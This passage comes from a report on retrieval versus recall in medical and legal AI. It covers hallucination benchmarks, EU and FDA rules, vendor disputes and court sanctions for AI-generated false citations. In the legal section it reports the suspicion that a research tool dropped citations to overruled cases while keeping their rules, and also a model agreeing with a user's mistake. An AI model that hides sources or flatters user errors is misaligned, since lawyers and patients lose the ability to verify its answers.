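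The logging rule also leaves a gap. For most systems, Article 12 doesn't specify that the log must contain the retrieved passages, so a provider might record only the time, the question and the answer. That wouldn't be enough to find out why a patient received the wrong dose. tairc, in *When Retrieval Makes an Answer Sound Safer Than It Is*, lists what an institution should be able to reconstruct:

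- the original question and any rewritten search query
- the version of the corpus
- the retrieved documents, their ranking and the exact passages that the model received
- the model and its settings
- the claims in the answer and their citations

A hospital should record what the reviewer saw, what they decided and when, because it can't calculate the share of errors caught without these details. It can write all of this into its contract with the provider.

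The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as AI for judges, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A hospital that buys a dosing system now may use it for more than a year and a half before these duties apply. Until then, the hospital has to secure the logs and the override through its contract.

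## Choosing for medicine

The most useful medical evidence comes from studies that put the same questions to the same model with and without documents.

### The same model with and without a guideline

In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 questions from the German guideline on mouth cancer and put them to five models. Each model answered from memory and also with five passages that a search had picked from the guideline's 156 pages.

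An automatic grader, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each answer with a reference answer taken from the guideline. It flagged a hallucination when an answer contradicted the reference or established knowledge, or contained invented specifics. It also scored each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

| Model | Answers with a hallucination, from memory | With the guideline | Gain in accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
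| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 2% | 0.36 (not significant) |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 4% | 0.30 (not significant) |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36% | 4% | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 6% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64% | 4% | 0.86 |
| All five | 42% | 4% | 0.64 |

Accuracy improved significantly only in the three weaker models. GPT-5 already averaged about 4.2 out of 5 from memory, so it had little room to improve, but its hallucination rate still fell from 28% to 4%. An answer that scores 4 can still contain an invented detail, such as a dose.

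At GPT-5's rates, 280 of 1,000 answers would contain a hallucination if the model answered from memory, compared with 40 if it used the retrieved guideline. Doctors reviewing the answers from memory would have to catch 86% of the hallucinated ones (1 − 40/280) to let through no more than retrieval would without review.

The test favors retrieval in some ways. The researchers wrote every question from the document the retrieval system searched, and 17 of the 50 asked how strongly the guideline recommends something, which a model can't work out from general medical knowledge. They also told the models to follow current guidelines but didn't name this one, so sound advice from another country's guideline could count as a hallucination.

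The size of the drop also depends on who counted the hallucinations. In an earlier round, three surgeons flagged them in 7.3% of answers from a GPT-5 system with the guideline, and in 1.3% to 10% of answers from four models without it. Vollmer and colleagues rely on the later, automatic count, which had an overall rate of 18.2%, close to the surgeons' 16.5% for the later answers. But the surgeons weren't neutral. Even after the researchers removed the citations, the surgeons could tell 98.5% of the time whether an answer had used the guideline, and the automatic grader may share their bias.

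Some of the remaining errors came from the search. When the researchers gave DeepSeek the correct section directly, the grader found no hallucinations in its answers. They tried this with only one model, but the result suggests that a hospital with a good model should improve its search before paying for a better model.

An experiment with older models shows a similar pattern. *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* (Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 449 multiple-choice questions from a cardiology self-assessment program, with and without a search of 123 guidelines and textbook documents. All 14 improved with the search, nine of them significantly. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, rose from about 25% to 57.5%, while DeepSeek R1, the strongest, rose only from 86.9% to 88.1%.

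### Checking a remembered answer against the guideline

Those systems searched first and then wrote. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, tested the reverse order on four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology:

1. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory.
2. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into single claims.
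3. The cheaper model compared each claim about a guideline with five retrieved passages.
4. If the passages seemed to refute a claim, GPT-5.4 rewrote it, and the check started again, up to three times.

The researchers ran each of four search settings three times, which produced 1,920 final answers. They report that 32 of these, or 1.7%, still contained a genuine error. Each answer cost less than two cents.

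The 1.7% covers only errors that the checker flagged and the system failed to fix. To find errors the checker missed, a hospital doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing its verdicts. From this sample, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 of 14,274, which is nearly one for every four answers. The estimate is rough because the doctor found only five errors. All five were small deviations, such as a heart rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. Still, a buyer shouldn't read 1.7% as the share of answers that contain an error.

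The checker also raised many false alarms. Of its 606 initial flags, only 284 (47%) marked genuine hallucinations. Another 235 were the checker's own mistakes, and the rest concerned claims that matched another source or another version of the guideline. False alarms did damage because the system rewrote answers in response to them, and rewriting introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors still flagged in the final answers.

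A hospital could therefore keep the check but leave out the automatic rewriting, and show the doctor the disputed claim beside the passage. A second checker would help choose which accepted claims a person should review. When a stronger model disputed a claim that the first checker had accepted, the claim was wrong in 3 of 11 cases, compared with 2 of 89 when both accepted it.

The study included no system that searched before writing, so it doesn't show which order is safer. Answering from memory, GPT-5.4, a strong recent model, made at least one confirmed error on 39 of the 160 questions across three runs. About two-thirds of the confirmed errors misstated a number or the strength of a guideline's recommendation. Errors like these are hard for a doctor to notice because the rest of the answer is right.

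### Open web or approved sources

A hospital that wants retrieval can let the system search the whole web or only approved sites. Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, using 130 questions based on guidelines from the American Academy of Neurology. They tested three models from Perplexity, which combines web search with language models. The approved sites were those of the academy and its journals. Neurologists graded the answers as correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which system had produced them.

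| Perplexity model | Correct, open web | Correct, approved sites only |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60% | 78% |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% |

The restriction helped all three models, but it improved safety less than it appears to in the table. In the two stronger models, the gain came mostly from inaccurate answers becoming correct, while the share of wrong answers, which included potentially harmful advice, hardly changed. Wrong answers fell clearly only in the basic model, by about a third from 11.7%.

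The approved sites also held the guidelines behind the questions, so the list was nearly ideal for the test. It would be of little use for a question about ramipril. A hospital needs a list for each specialty, plus drug labels, and has to test whether the system declines to answer when the listed sites don't contain the answer. Open search has its own risks. Fan and colleagues found that it leaves many medical claims without a sound source, and it can also bring in planted pages.

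All the Perplexity models had search, so the study compares two kinds of retrieval, not retrieval with recall.

### A study in which retrieval didn't help

*Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis* (Rewthamrongsris, Thongchotchat and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known counterexample. Infective endocarditis is a life-threatening heart infection that can start when dental work lets bacteria into the blood, so high-risk patients take antibiotics beforehand. The researchers wrote 28 true-or-false questions about the 2021 American Heart Association guideline and asked each model every question five times. For three models, they compared the results with those from their earlier study, which did not use retrieval.

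With no extra instruction, retrieval lowered the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and left GPT-4o's unchanged at 78.6%. When the prompt began "You are an experienced dentist", retrieval raised accuracy for GPT-4o and Gemini and lowered it for Claude. None of these differences was statistically significant. The test had 28 questions, so each one accounted for 3.6 percentage points of accuracy.

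The scoring may explain part of the drop. The researchers counted a reply as incorrect if it declined to answer or expressed uncertainty. A model would therefore lose a point if it correctly reported that the passages contained no answer, which is behavior a hospital wants. The result is weak evidence that retrieval does harm, but a good reason to test a retrieval system before assuming it helps.

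In *Re: Evaluating RAG-LLMs for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, a letter to the journal, Mourão and Juliasse (2026) object to using overall accuracy to measure safety. Withholding antibiotics from a patient with an artificial heart valve can be fatal, while giving them to a low-risk patient usually does much less harm. Two models with 83% accuracy can therefore carry very different risks, depending on which errors they make. A hospital testing a model's dosing answers should likewise count doses that are too high separately from doses that are too low.

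### General models against clinical products

Hospitals usually have to choose between finished products. Two studies from June 2026 compared general models with products built for doctors and reached opposite conclusions. The main medical product in both was OpenEvidence, which searches medical literature and gives references. US physicians send it more than a million questions a day. One of the studies also covered UpToDate Expert AI, from the publisher of a widely used clinical reference.

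*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, first version posted December 2025) compared general models with two clinical products on 1,000 questions. Half came from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and half from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of realistic health conversations. General models beat both clinical products, and OpenAI's GPT-5 came first.

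*Nature Medicine* published a much-revised version in June 2026, along with the reviewers' reports and the researchers' replies in a *Peer Review File*.

| Reviewers' objection | Researchers' response |
|---|---|
| OpenAI wrote HealthBench, an OpenAI model graded the answers, and an OpenAI model won | They replaced the grader with a panel of models from three companies and added ratings by physicians |
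| The models may have seen the public questions in training | They added 100 unpublished queries that clinicians had sent to their hospital's own GPT system |
| They queried the products through a browser but the general models through a developer interface | They called this unavoidable, because the products offered them no such interface, and listed it as a limitation |
| Two products and three models are too few to judge whole categories | They removed the group comparison and compared single systems |

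Twelve physicians rated answers to the 100 real queries on a scale from 1 to 4, without knowing which system had written them. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.62, GPT-5.2 3.54 and Claude Opus 4.6 3.52, while OpenEvidence scored 3.24 and UpToDate's product 3.17. Every physician ranked the general models above the two products.

The gap may have little to do with safety. The systems didn't differ significantly in harmful content or hallucinations, although 100 queries are too few to reveal a small difference. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, which the researchers see as a weakness in communication, not knowledge. UpToDate's product declined 19% of the queries, which makes it less useful, but declining can be the right response when its sources don't cover a dosing question.

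After the revision, one reviewer still objected that the general models were used both to answer HealthBench questions and to grade the answers, and that the study didn't compare the quality of citations. The lack of a citation comparison matters most to a hospital that wants its doctors to check answers, because a clear answer with poor references would have scored well in this study.

The companies objected too. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the study. OpenEvidence alleges that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest because they had asked to use its software for a competing product and it had refused. UpToDate criticized the small sample, which others can't reproduce because the researchers released only some of the real queries. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that they stand by the results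 and disclosed their interests as the journal requires.

### The study that favored OpenEvidence

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 620 questions that physicians had sent to OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026. In a survey, 149 physicians compared pairs of unlabeled answers to questions in their own specialty. The answers came from OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

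The researchers scored each system by subtracting the percentage of comparisons it lost from the percentage it won. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored 24.7 points, Claude and Gemini were close to zero, and GPT-5.5 scored −21.1. Many comparisons were ties. For example, physicians rated OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons, less accurate in 15%, and about equally accurate in the rest.

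The lead doesn't show how often any system was wrong, because a physician may prefer the better of two correct answers or the less harmful of two wrong ones. When the researchers counted only answers rated "much better", OpenEvidence's net lead on accuracy shrank to 9.6 points.

OpenEvidence supplied the questions for the study, helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. None of the researchers has ties to the company. They fixed their analysis in advance, carried it out without knowing which system was which, and released the questions, answers and ratings.

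The choice of physicians is a bigger concern. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the survey. About half of those who took part had an account with the company. Its lead was smaller among physicians without an account, but still 22.6 points, so loyal users don't explain most of the result.

The physicians also rated which answer was easier to verify, but they agreed barely more than chance would predict. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance from 0% for none to 100% for perfect agreement, was 9% for verifiability, compared with 23% to 38% for the other four qualities. In the main analysis, the physicians saw no citations, so they had to judge from the text how easy an answer would be to check.

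A second group did see citations, and OpenEvidence's lead on verifiability rose from 26 to 60 points. The increase suggests physicians like how OpenEvidence presents references, but it doesn't show that the references support the answers. The median physician took about two minutes to compare two answers on all five qualities, too little time to check many references.

### Why neither study compares recall with retrieval

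The general models could search the web in both studies. Feng and colleagues turned web search on for all three, and the *Peer Review File* quotes the same setting from the revised methods of the other study. The results therefore compare products that retrieve from medical literature with general models that can retrieve from the web. Some of the general models' answers may still have come from memory, since a model can have a search tool without using it.

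The products also differ in more than their sources. OpenEvidence and UpToDate don't disclose how their systems work, so outsiders can't separate the effect of the documents from that of the model or the writing style. Comparing the general models with OpenEvidence therefore wouldn't show whether recall or retrieval works better. To find out, a hospital would have to test the same model with and without retrieval, as Vollmer and colleagues did.

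The two studies may disagree partly because their real questions came from different sources. The general models won in the study that took questions from a hospital's GPT system, and OpenEvidence won in the study that took them from OpenEvidence. Doctors may send different kinds of questions to the two tools. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the studies also disagreed on HealthBench questions. For those, the first study used a panel of models to score the answers, while the second had physicians compare them in pairs. The studies also tested different versions of the systems.

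OpenEvidence ranked in the middle in earlier tests. It answered 82% of Masanneck and colleagues' neurology questions correctly, about the same as Perplexity's better models on the open web. On Tarabanis and colleagues' cardiology questions it scored 81.3%, about the same as GPT-4o without retrieval. A hospital shouldn't buy or reject it based on a single ranking.

None of these studies followed patients, so the case for retrieval in medicine rests on better answers and easier checking rather than proof that patients do better. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 studies of retrieval in health care and found that 89% had tested their systems only offline, away from clinical work. Only 14% had checked the evidence at a fine-grained level, such as claim by claim.

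### The US rule on reviewing the basis of advice

In the United States, a doctor's ability to check an answer also has legal weight. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes decision-support software from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't process or analyze medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitors.
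2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

The FDA explains how it reads these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it revised in January 2026. For the fourth condition, it recommends a plain-language description of the software's purpose, logic, underlying data and validation results. The software should also show the patient information it used and point out anything missing. The FDA doesn't expect software for time-critical decisions to meet the condition, because the professional has no time to review the basis for its recommendations.

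Retrieval makes the fourth condition much easier to meet, although the law doesn't mention citations. If a system answers the ramipril question with a limit of 2.5 mg, the patient's GFR of 25 and the matching row of the current label, the doctor can see what the advice depends on and disagree with it. If the limit comes from the model's memory, the developer can describe how it trained the model but not what the figure is based on.

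A link alone may not be enough, because a doctor can't realistically review a recommendation if the link leads to the first page of a 156-page guideline. The condition also applies to what the software is designed to allow rather than how doctors use it, and automation bias can lead them to accept a wrong dose even when the evidence is in front of them.

Software that fails a condition is still legal, but the FDA may treat it as a device, which can mean a review before sale. The FDA chooses not to enforce the device requirements for some low-risk software, though. The exclusion never covers software that advises patients directly. A vendor that describes its product as "not a medical device" is stating its legal classification, not a test result. The FDA has probably not reviewed such a product, so the hospital's own testing matters more.

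### Which clinical questions need a source

The choice can depend on the question. Adam Rodman, a physician and researcher quoted by Spichak, uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and takes difficult cases to a general model for a second opinion. The table applies a similar division to the ramipril case, a local protocol, a difficult diagnosis and four slightly shortened questions from Feng and colleagues' published sample.

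| Question | What the answer should rest on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What is the maximum dose of ramipril at a GFR of 25? | The current label or formulary, quoted | An exact and rarely repeated figure that can injure the patient if it is wrong |
| Is oral fluconazole contraindicated in pregnancy? | The current label and guideline, cited | A wrong answer can lead directly to harm |
| Does another pneumococcal vaccine dose fit current recommendations? | The recommendation in force, with its date | The advice changes |
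| What does our hospital's protocol require? | The protocol itself | The model has probably never seen it |
| What else could explain this patient's symptoms? | Recall for ideas, a source before any treatment | The doctor tests each idea against the patient |
| What size separates a lung nodule from a lung mass? | Recall when studying, a source when it decides the next step | A widely repeated definition, but still a threshold |
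| Why do dopamine agonists cause nausea? | Recall | Textbook knowledge that rarely changes, and no dose depends on it |

A hospital can let a model answer from memory on stable, widely repeated facts, but only when there is a further check before a mistake could affect treatment. The strength of the model matters less than it may seem. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, both strong models, made errors on roughly a quarter of the guideline questions when answering from memory, although the two studies counted errors differently.

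The hospital shouldn't leave this sorting to the doctor or the model, because one conversation can move between rows of the table. A doctor who asks how ramipril works may next ask how much to give. The software can instead apply the rule for doses to any answer that contains a threshold, a contraindication or a recommendation to treat. Under that rule, it either quotes an approved source or declines to answer.

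In an emergency such as a cardiac arrest, a doctor has no time to read a cited passage, and without that check, a cited answer is no safer than one from the model's memory. The hospital can have a pharmacist prepare and check the doses in advance, so that the doctor can read them from a fixed chart instead of asking a model.

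## Choosing for law

A drug label states the dose limit in one place, and a hospital can replace the label when the limit changes. But much of the law in the United States and England comes from court judgments, and a later judgment can end an earlier one's legal force without changing its text. A legal answer therefore has to cite an authority, usually a statute or a judgment, that exists, is still good law, binds the court deciding the case, and establishes the point the lawyer wants to prove.

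### A real case that fails three of the four

Suppose a lawyer in Nevada asks an AI tool whether police may search an entire car when the driver can't produce identification. The tool answers yes and cites *In re Arturo D.*, a 2002 California Supreme Court decision. The citation is correct, and the case does concern police who searched cars after drivers failed to produce documents.

| Condition | *Arturo D.* | How the lawyer can find out |
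|---|---|---|
| It exists | Yes | Look up the citation |
| It is still good law | No, the same court overruled it in 2019, in *People v. Lopez* | Use a citator, a database that tracks how later judgments treat each case |
| It binds the court | No, a California judgment doesn't bind a court in Nevada | Compare the court that decided it with the court hearing the case |
| It stands for the proposition | No, it allowed only a limited search of places where the documents might be | Read the judgment |

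The example adapts a real error reported in *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024). Lexis+ AI, a research product from LexisNexis, presented the rule in *Arturo D.* as current law and cited *Lopez* for it. A lawyer who opened the link to *Lopez* would have seen the judgment that proves the answer wrong.

Some safeguards that work for drug labels are weaker for law. A program that checks quotations word for word can't identify whose position is being quoted, and a judgment describes both sides' arguments and the rulings of lower courts before giving the court's own ruling. In one answer, Westlaw's research tool reported that a court had recognized players' full intellectual property rights in the online game *Second Life*. The words came from the court's description of an announcement by the defendant, the company behind the game.

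Removing superseded documents is also harder, because an overruled judgment may still be good law on other points. Westlaw red-flags a case that is no longer good law on at least one point. Magesh and colleagues suspect that its AI tool suppressed citations to flagged cases but kept statements drawn from them. One answer gave an exception to a rule about courts' powers without a citation. The wording matched a Missouri judgment that a higher court had overruled on that issue. If Magesh and colleagues are right, the tool hid the source that would have exposed the error. A safer design would tell the model which points are no longer good law before it writes.

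A citator can also show that a cited case is still good law when the rule taken from it is not. When asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI applied a standard that the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It cited a judgment that no court had overturned, but that judgment only described the older case the standard came from.

### The first systematic test of legal research products

In the spring of 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested three products on 202 questions for a study published in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025. They registered the questions in advance, so they couldn't pick the ones that made the products fail. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. One question asked whether employers in the Sixth Circuit,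 a federal appeals region, must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult.

People with legal expertise graded every answer. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it made a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim. They counted it as incomplete if the tool declined to answer, or if the answer was correct but cited nothing for its key claims. The last column of the table leaves out incomplete answers.

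| Product | Accurate (%) | Incomplete (%) | Hallucinated (%) | Hallucinated, of complete answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 | 46 |

OpenAI's GPT-4, answering the same questions from memory, hallucinated on 43% of them. All three products hallucinated less often, but Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI did so largely by completing fewer answers. When those two did respond, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Ask Practical Law AI often gave no answer because it searches only practice guides written by its publisher's lawyers.

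The products also differ from GPT-4 in ways other than their use of documents. The researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably made it guess more.

The products listed the documents they had retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could compare these with the answers and infer what had caused the hallucinations. They report each cause as a share of a product's hallucinations, and one hallucination can have several causes. Multiplying each share by the product's hallucination rate gives the number of affected answers per 100 questions.

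| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| The source didn't apply (wrong court, wrong statute or overruled) | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| The model reasoned wrongly or misread the text | 5 | 20 | 8 |
| The model agreed with the user's mistake | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool had search failures about equally often. Westlaw's tool made more errors overall, but nearly all of the extra ones came from how the model used the retrieved documents, so a better search would have prevented few of them. Several of these answers stated the opposite of what a court had held.

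Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers have more chances to include an error. If Westlaw made errors at Lexis's rate per word, about 26% of its answers would contain at least one (1 − 0.83^(350/219)). Length therefore explains perhaps half of the gap between Lexis's 17% and Westlaw's 33%.

### The vendors' objections

The study first appeared in May 2024 without Westlaw's tool, because Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, had refused three requests for access. In a statement quoted in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), the company then complained that Ask Practical Law AI was the wrong product to judge it by and that researchers should test a product for its intended purpose. Thomson Reuters soon granted access to the Westlaw tool. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw’s AI Hallucinates*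 (2024) reports that this tool hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of its LexisNexis rival.

Thomson Reuters responded that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), the company used hundreds of real research questions, had two lawyers grade each answer and asked a more senior lawyer to settle disagreements. LexisNexis told Lerner, a reporter at Law360 Pulse, that its internal research also showed a lower hallucination rate.

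Much of the difference may come from the questions. Magesh and colleagues chose hard ones and don't present their rates as typical of everyday use. Scoring matters less, since Westlaw's tool would have been only 67% accurate even if every incomplete answer had counted as correct. Nobody outside Thomson Reuters can explain the rest of the difference, because the company hasn't published its test data.

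The vendors also used narrower definitions. LexisNexis promised in 2024 that all its linked citations were "hallucination-free", which a product can achieve by linking only to real documents. That promise covers only the first of the four conditions.

Both companies have since released new products, LexisNexis's Protégé in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel Legal that August. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) therefore advises caution in applying the old results. A firm shouldn't quote 17% or 33% as the error rate of a current product, but it can still reuse the study's questions and its definition of a hallucination. The problem persists in newer models. Even with web search, about a third of the legal claims that Fan and colleagues checked lacked a sound source.

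### Later tests, without the market leaders

The evaluation company Vals AI tested legal research in July 2025 with 200 questions from large US law firms. Its *VLAIR* (2025) compares three smaller legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT, which could search the web, and with lawyers who used no generative AI. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were missing. Vendors had signed up to have their research tools tested in an earlier report, but chose not to take part once Vals made research a separate study.

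The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The legal products averaged 80% on accuracy, the same as ChatGPT. They scored 6 points higher than ChatGPT for their sources, so a specialized database improved the citations more than the answers. ChatGPT's sources were better only on questions that needed the latest information.

These scores can't serve as error rates, so a firm can't tell from a score of 78% how many answers would have misled a court. Accuracy counted for 50% of the total, sources for 40% and presentation for 10%. Graders could give two of the three points for sources to an answer that cited superseded law or a court whose rulings weren't binding. With those two points, an otherwise perfect answer would score about 87% (50 + 2/3 × 40 + 10).

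The test also made the third condition easier to meet, because the questions named the jurisdiction to search. On the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, scores still averaged 14 points lower. When ChatGPT couldn't find a judgment, it sometimes answered from memory and earned partial credit, though a lawyer would want the tool to stop instead of answering.

In 2026 attention moved from single questions to whole assignments. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks that the legal AI company Harvey built across 24 practice areas. In one task, an AI agent receives the files for a $458 million acquisition. It must find every contract clause that a change of ownership would trigger and write a memo for the deal team and the board. The agent fails the task if the memo misses any of 57 criteria. Harvey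 reasons that a report with eight of ten risks is incomplete because either missing risk could change the deal.

Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) gives results from November for 120 unpublished tasks. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the criteria but passed only 27% of the tasks. Tasks average about 60 criteria each, so a 3.7% failure rate means about two failures per task. If failures were spread at random, only about 10% of tasks would pass (0.963⁶⁰), so Argon's failures must be concentrated in some tasks.

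General rankings predicted these results poorly. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads Artificial Analysis' general index, passed 5% of the tasks and came 37th of 44. Its predecessor, Fable 5, had come first with 14.2% in a separate version of the test, described in Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026). The two versions use different software and different grading models, which may affect the scores as much as the change of model. A firm should therefore test the finished product as well as the model inside it.

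The results of Harvey's benchmark are more informative about omissions than about invented authorities, which the pass rate doesn't count separately. The agent also works from the client's files with internet access turned off, so the benchmark doesn't replace a test of legal research.

### A trial with law students

None of these tests shows what happens when people use the tools. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that comes closest to comparing recall with retrieval in actual use. Law students completed six legal tasks with Vincent AI, a legal product that uses retrieval; with o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model without retrieval; or with no AI.

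Vincent AI and o1-preview both improved the quality of the students' work. Statistically significant productivity gains ranged from about 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and from about 34% to 140% with o1-preview. The tools differed more in their errors. Students who used Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as students without AI. Those who used o1-preview produced more, but o1-preview also deepened their analysis.

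Retrieval therefore kept errors down while preserving most of the productivity gain. But the two tools also differed in their models and interfaces, so retrieval may not explain all of the difference in results. Newer models have also since replaced o1-preview.

### Sanctions for false citations

Courts began punishing lawyers for AI errors in 2023, when a New York lawyer filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Vals AI put the number of reported incidents worldwide at more than 370 by October 2025, including filings with incorrect legal analysis as well as invented citations. The total has certainly risen since then, and firms can look up the current number in the researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of such decisions.

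In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a court-appointed lawyer was appealing the longer sentence his client had received for a leading role in drug trafficking. A member of his staff uploaded court documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel, a research product from an established legal publisher, which produced a first draft of the brief. The lawyer worked on the draft for six hours and filed it. The judges became suspicious when they saw the file's name, "CoCounsel Skill Results".

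Every authority they then questioned was real, but the brief contained three quotations that appeared in none of them. It also misstated two judgments:

- In *Washington*, according to the brief, the court had reversed a longer sentence like the client's. The court had actually upheld it.
- In *Anthony*, according to the brief, nothing showed that the defendant had supervised anyone. The defendant had actually conceded the point, and the court had ruled for him because of how the law counts participants in a crime.

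A word-for-word check would have caught all three quotations in seconds. It would have missed the error about *Washington* if the tool had paired the false claim with a genuine sentence, and someone would have had to read the judgment to find it.

The lawyer had no disciplinary record in a 40-year career, and he admitted the mistake. The court still refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. The error also hurt his client, because a new lawyer had to file new briefs and the appeal took longer. The court stressed that citing real authorities didn't excuse the lawyer.

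The opinion doesn't explain how CoCounsel produced the errors, and one case can't show how often they occur. The worldwide count doesn't give an error rate either, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI without incident. It probably also overstates invented cases relative to misused ones, because a judge notices an invented case as soon as a search finds nothing, while a misdescribed case looks normal until someone reads it. A firm therefore can't use the count to judge whether retrieval is safer than recall.

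A single brief can contain both kinds of error. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, also from 2026, the same court sanctioned two Tennessee lawyers. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations* lists more than 24 fake citations, along with real sources that lacked the quoted words or didn't support the argument.

### The duty to verify

Long before AI, lawyers had to verify what they told a court. In the United States, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies the existing rules of professional conduct to generative AI. How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts may not need to reread every contract it summarizes. The opinion is stricter about court filings, for which the lawyer must review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any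 errors, including the omission of an authority that controls the case.

The English High Court set out a similar duty in *Ayinde* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five judgments that didn't exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on legal research his client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 cases cited didn't exist. The court ruled that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before relying on them. It warned that penalties range from public criticism to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police.

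These duties apply to either design, but they take more work to meet when a model answers from memory. The lawyer first has to find an authority for the rule, and may search for a long time before concluding that none exists. With retrieval, the lawyer can start by reading the cited judgment. The tool may still have missed a controlling case, so the lawyer also needs to search separately for contrary authority.

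The reading can take up much of the time that AI saves. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* reports that the law firm Paul Weiss tested an AI product for nearly a year and a half without developing concrete measures of its benefit, because checking the output took so much work. At ten minutes per citation, a brief with 30 citations takes five hours to check, which is still less than the six hours the lawyer in *Farris* spent on his draft.

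### Testing a product before relying on it

Since the largest vendors haven't published comparable results, a firm has to run its own test. It can write questions for each condition, using its own area of practice:

| Condition | What to ask | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| It exists | Notable opinions by a judge who never existed | Any opinion attributed to that judge |
| It is still good law | The current rule on 50 points where a court has overruled an earlier case | The old rule, with or without a citation |
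| It binds the court | 50 questions on which appeals courts disagree, each naming one court | Another court's rule presented as binding |
| It stands for the proposition | The outcome of 50 appeals that reversed the court below | The lower court's ruling presented as the result |

Lexis+ AI failed the first question in 2024. When asked about Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it named a real case that another judge had decided. The last row is meant to catch a mistake that Westlaw's tool made. The tool attributed a trial court's ruling to the Supreme Court of Alaska, which had reversed that ruling.

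If a product makes no errors on 50 questions of one kind, the firm can be fairly confident that its error rate on similar questions is below about 6%. A test of this size can rule out a bad product, but the firm still needs to check the answers of one that passes. The firm should repeat the test after each major update, because Magesh and colleagues saw answers change during their study.

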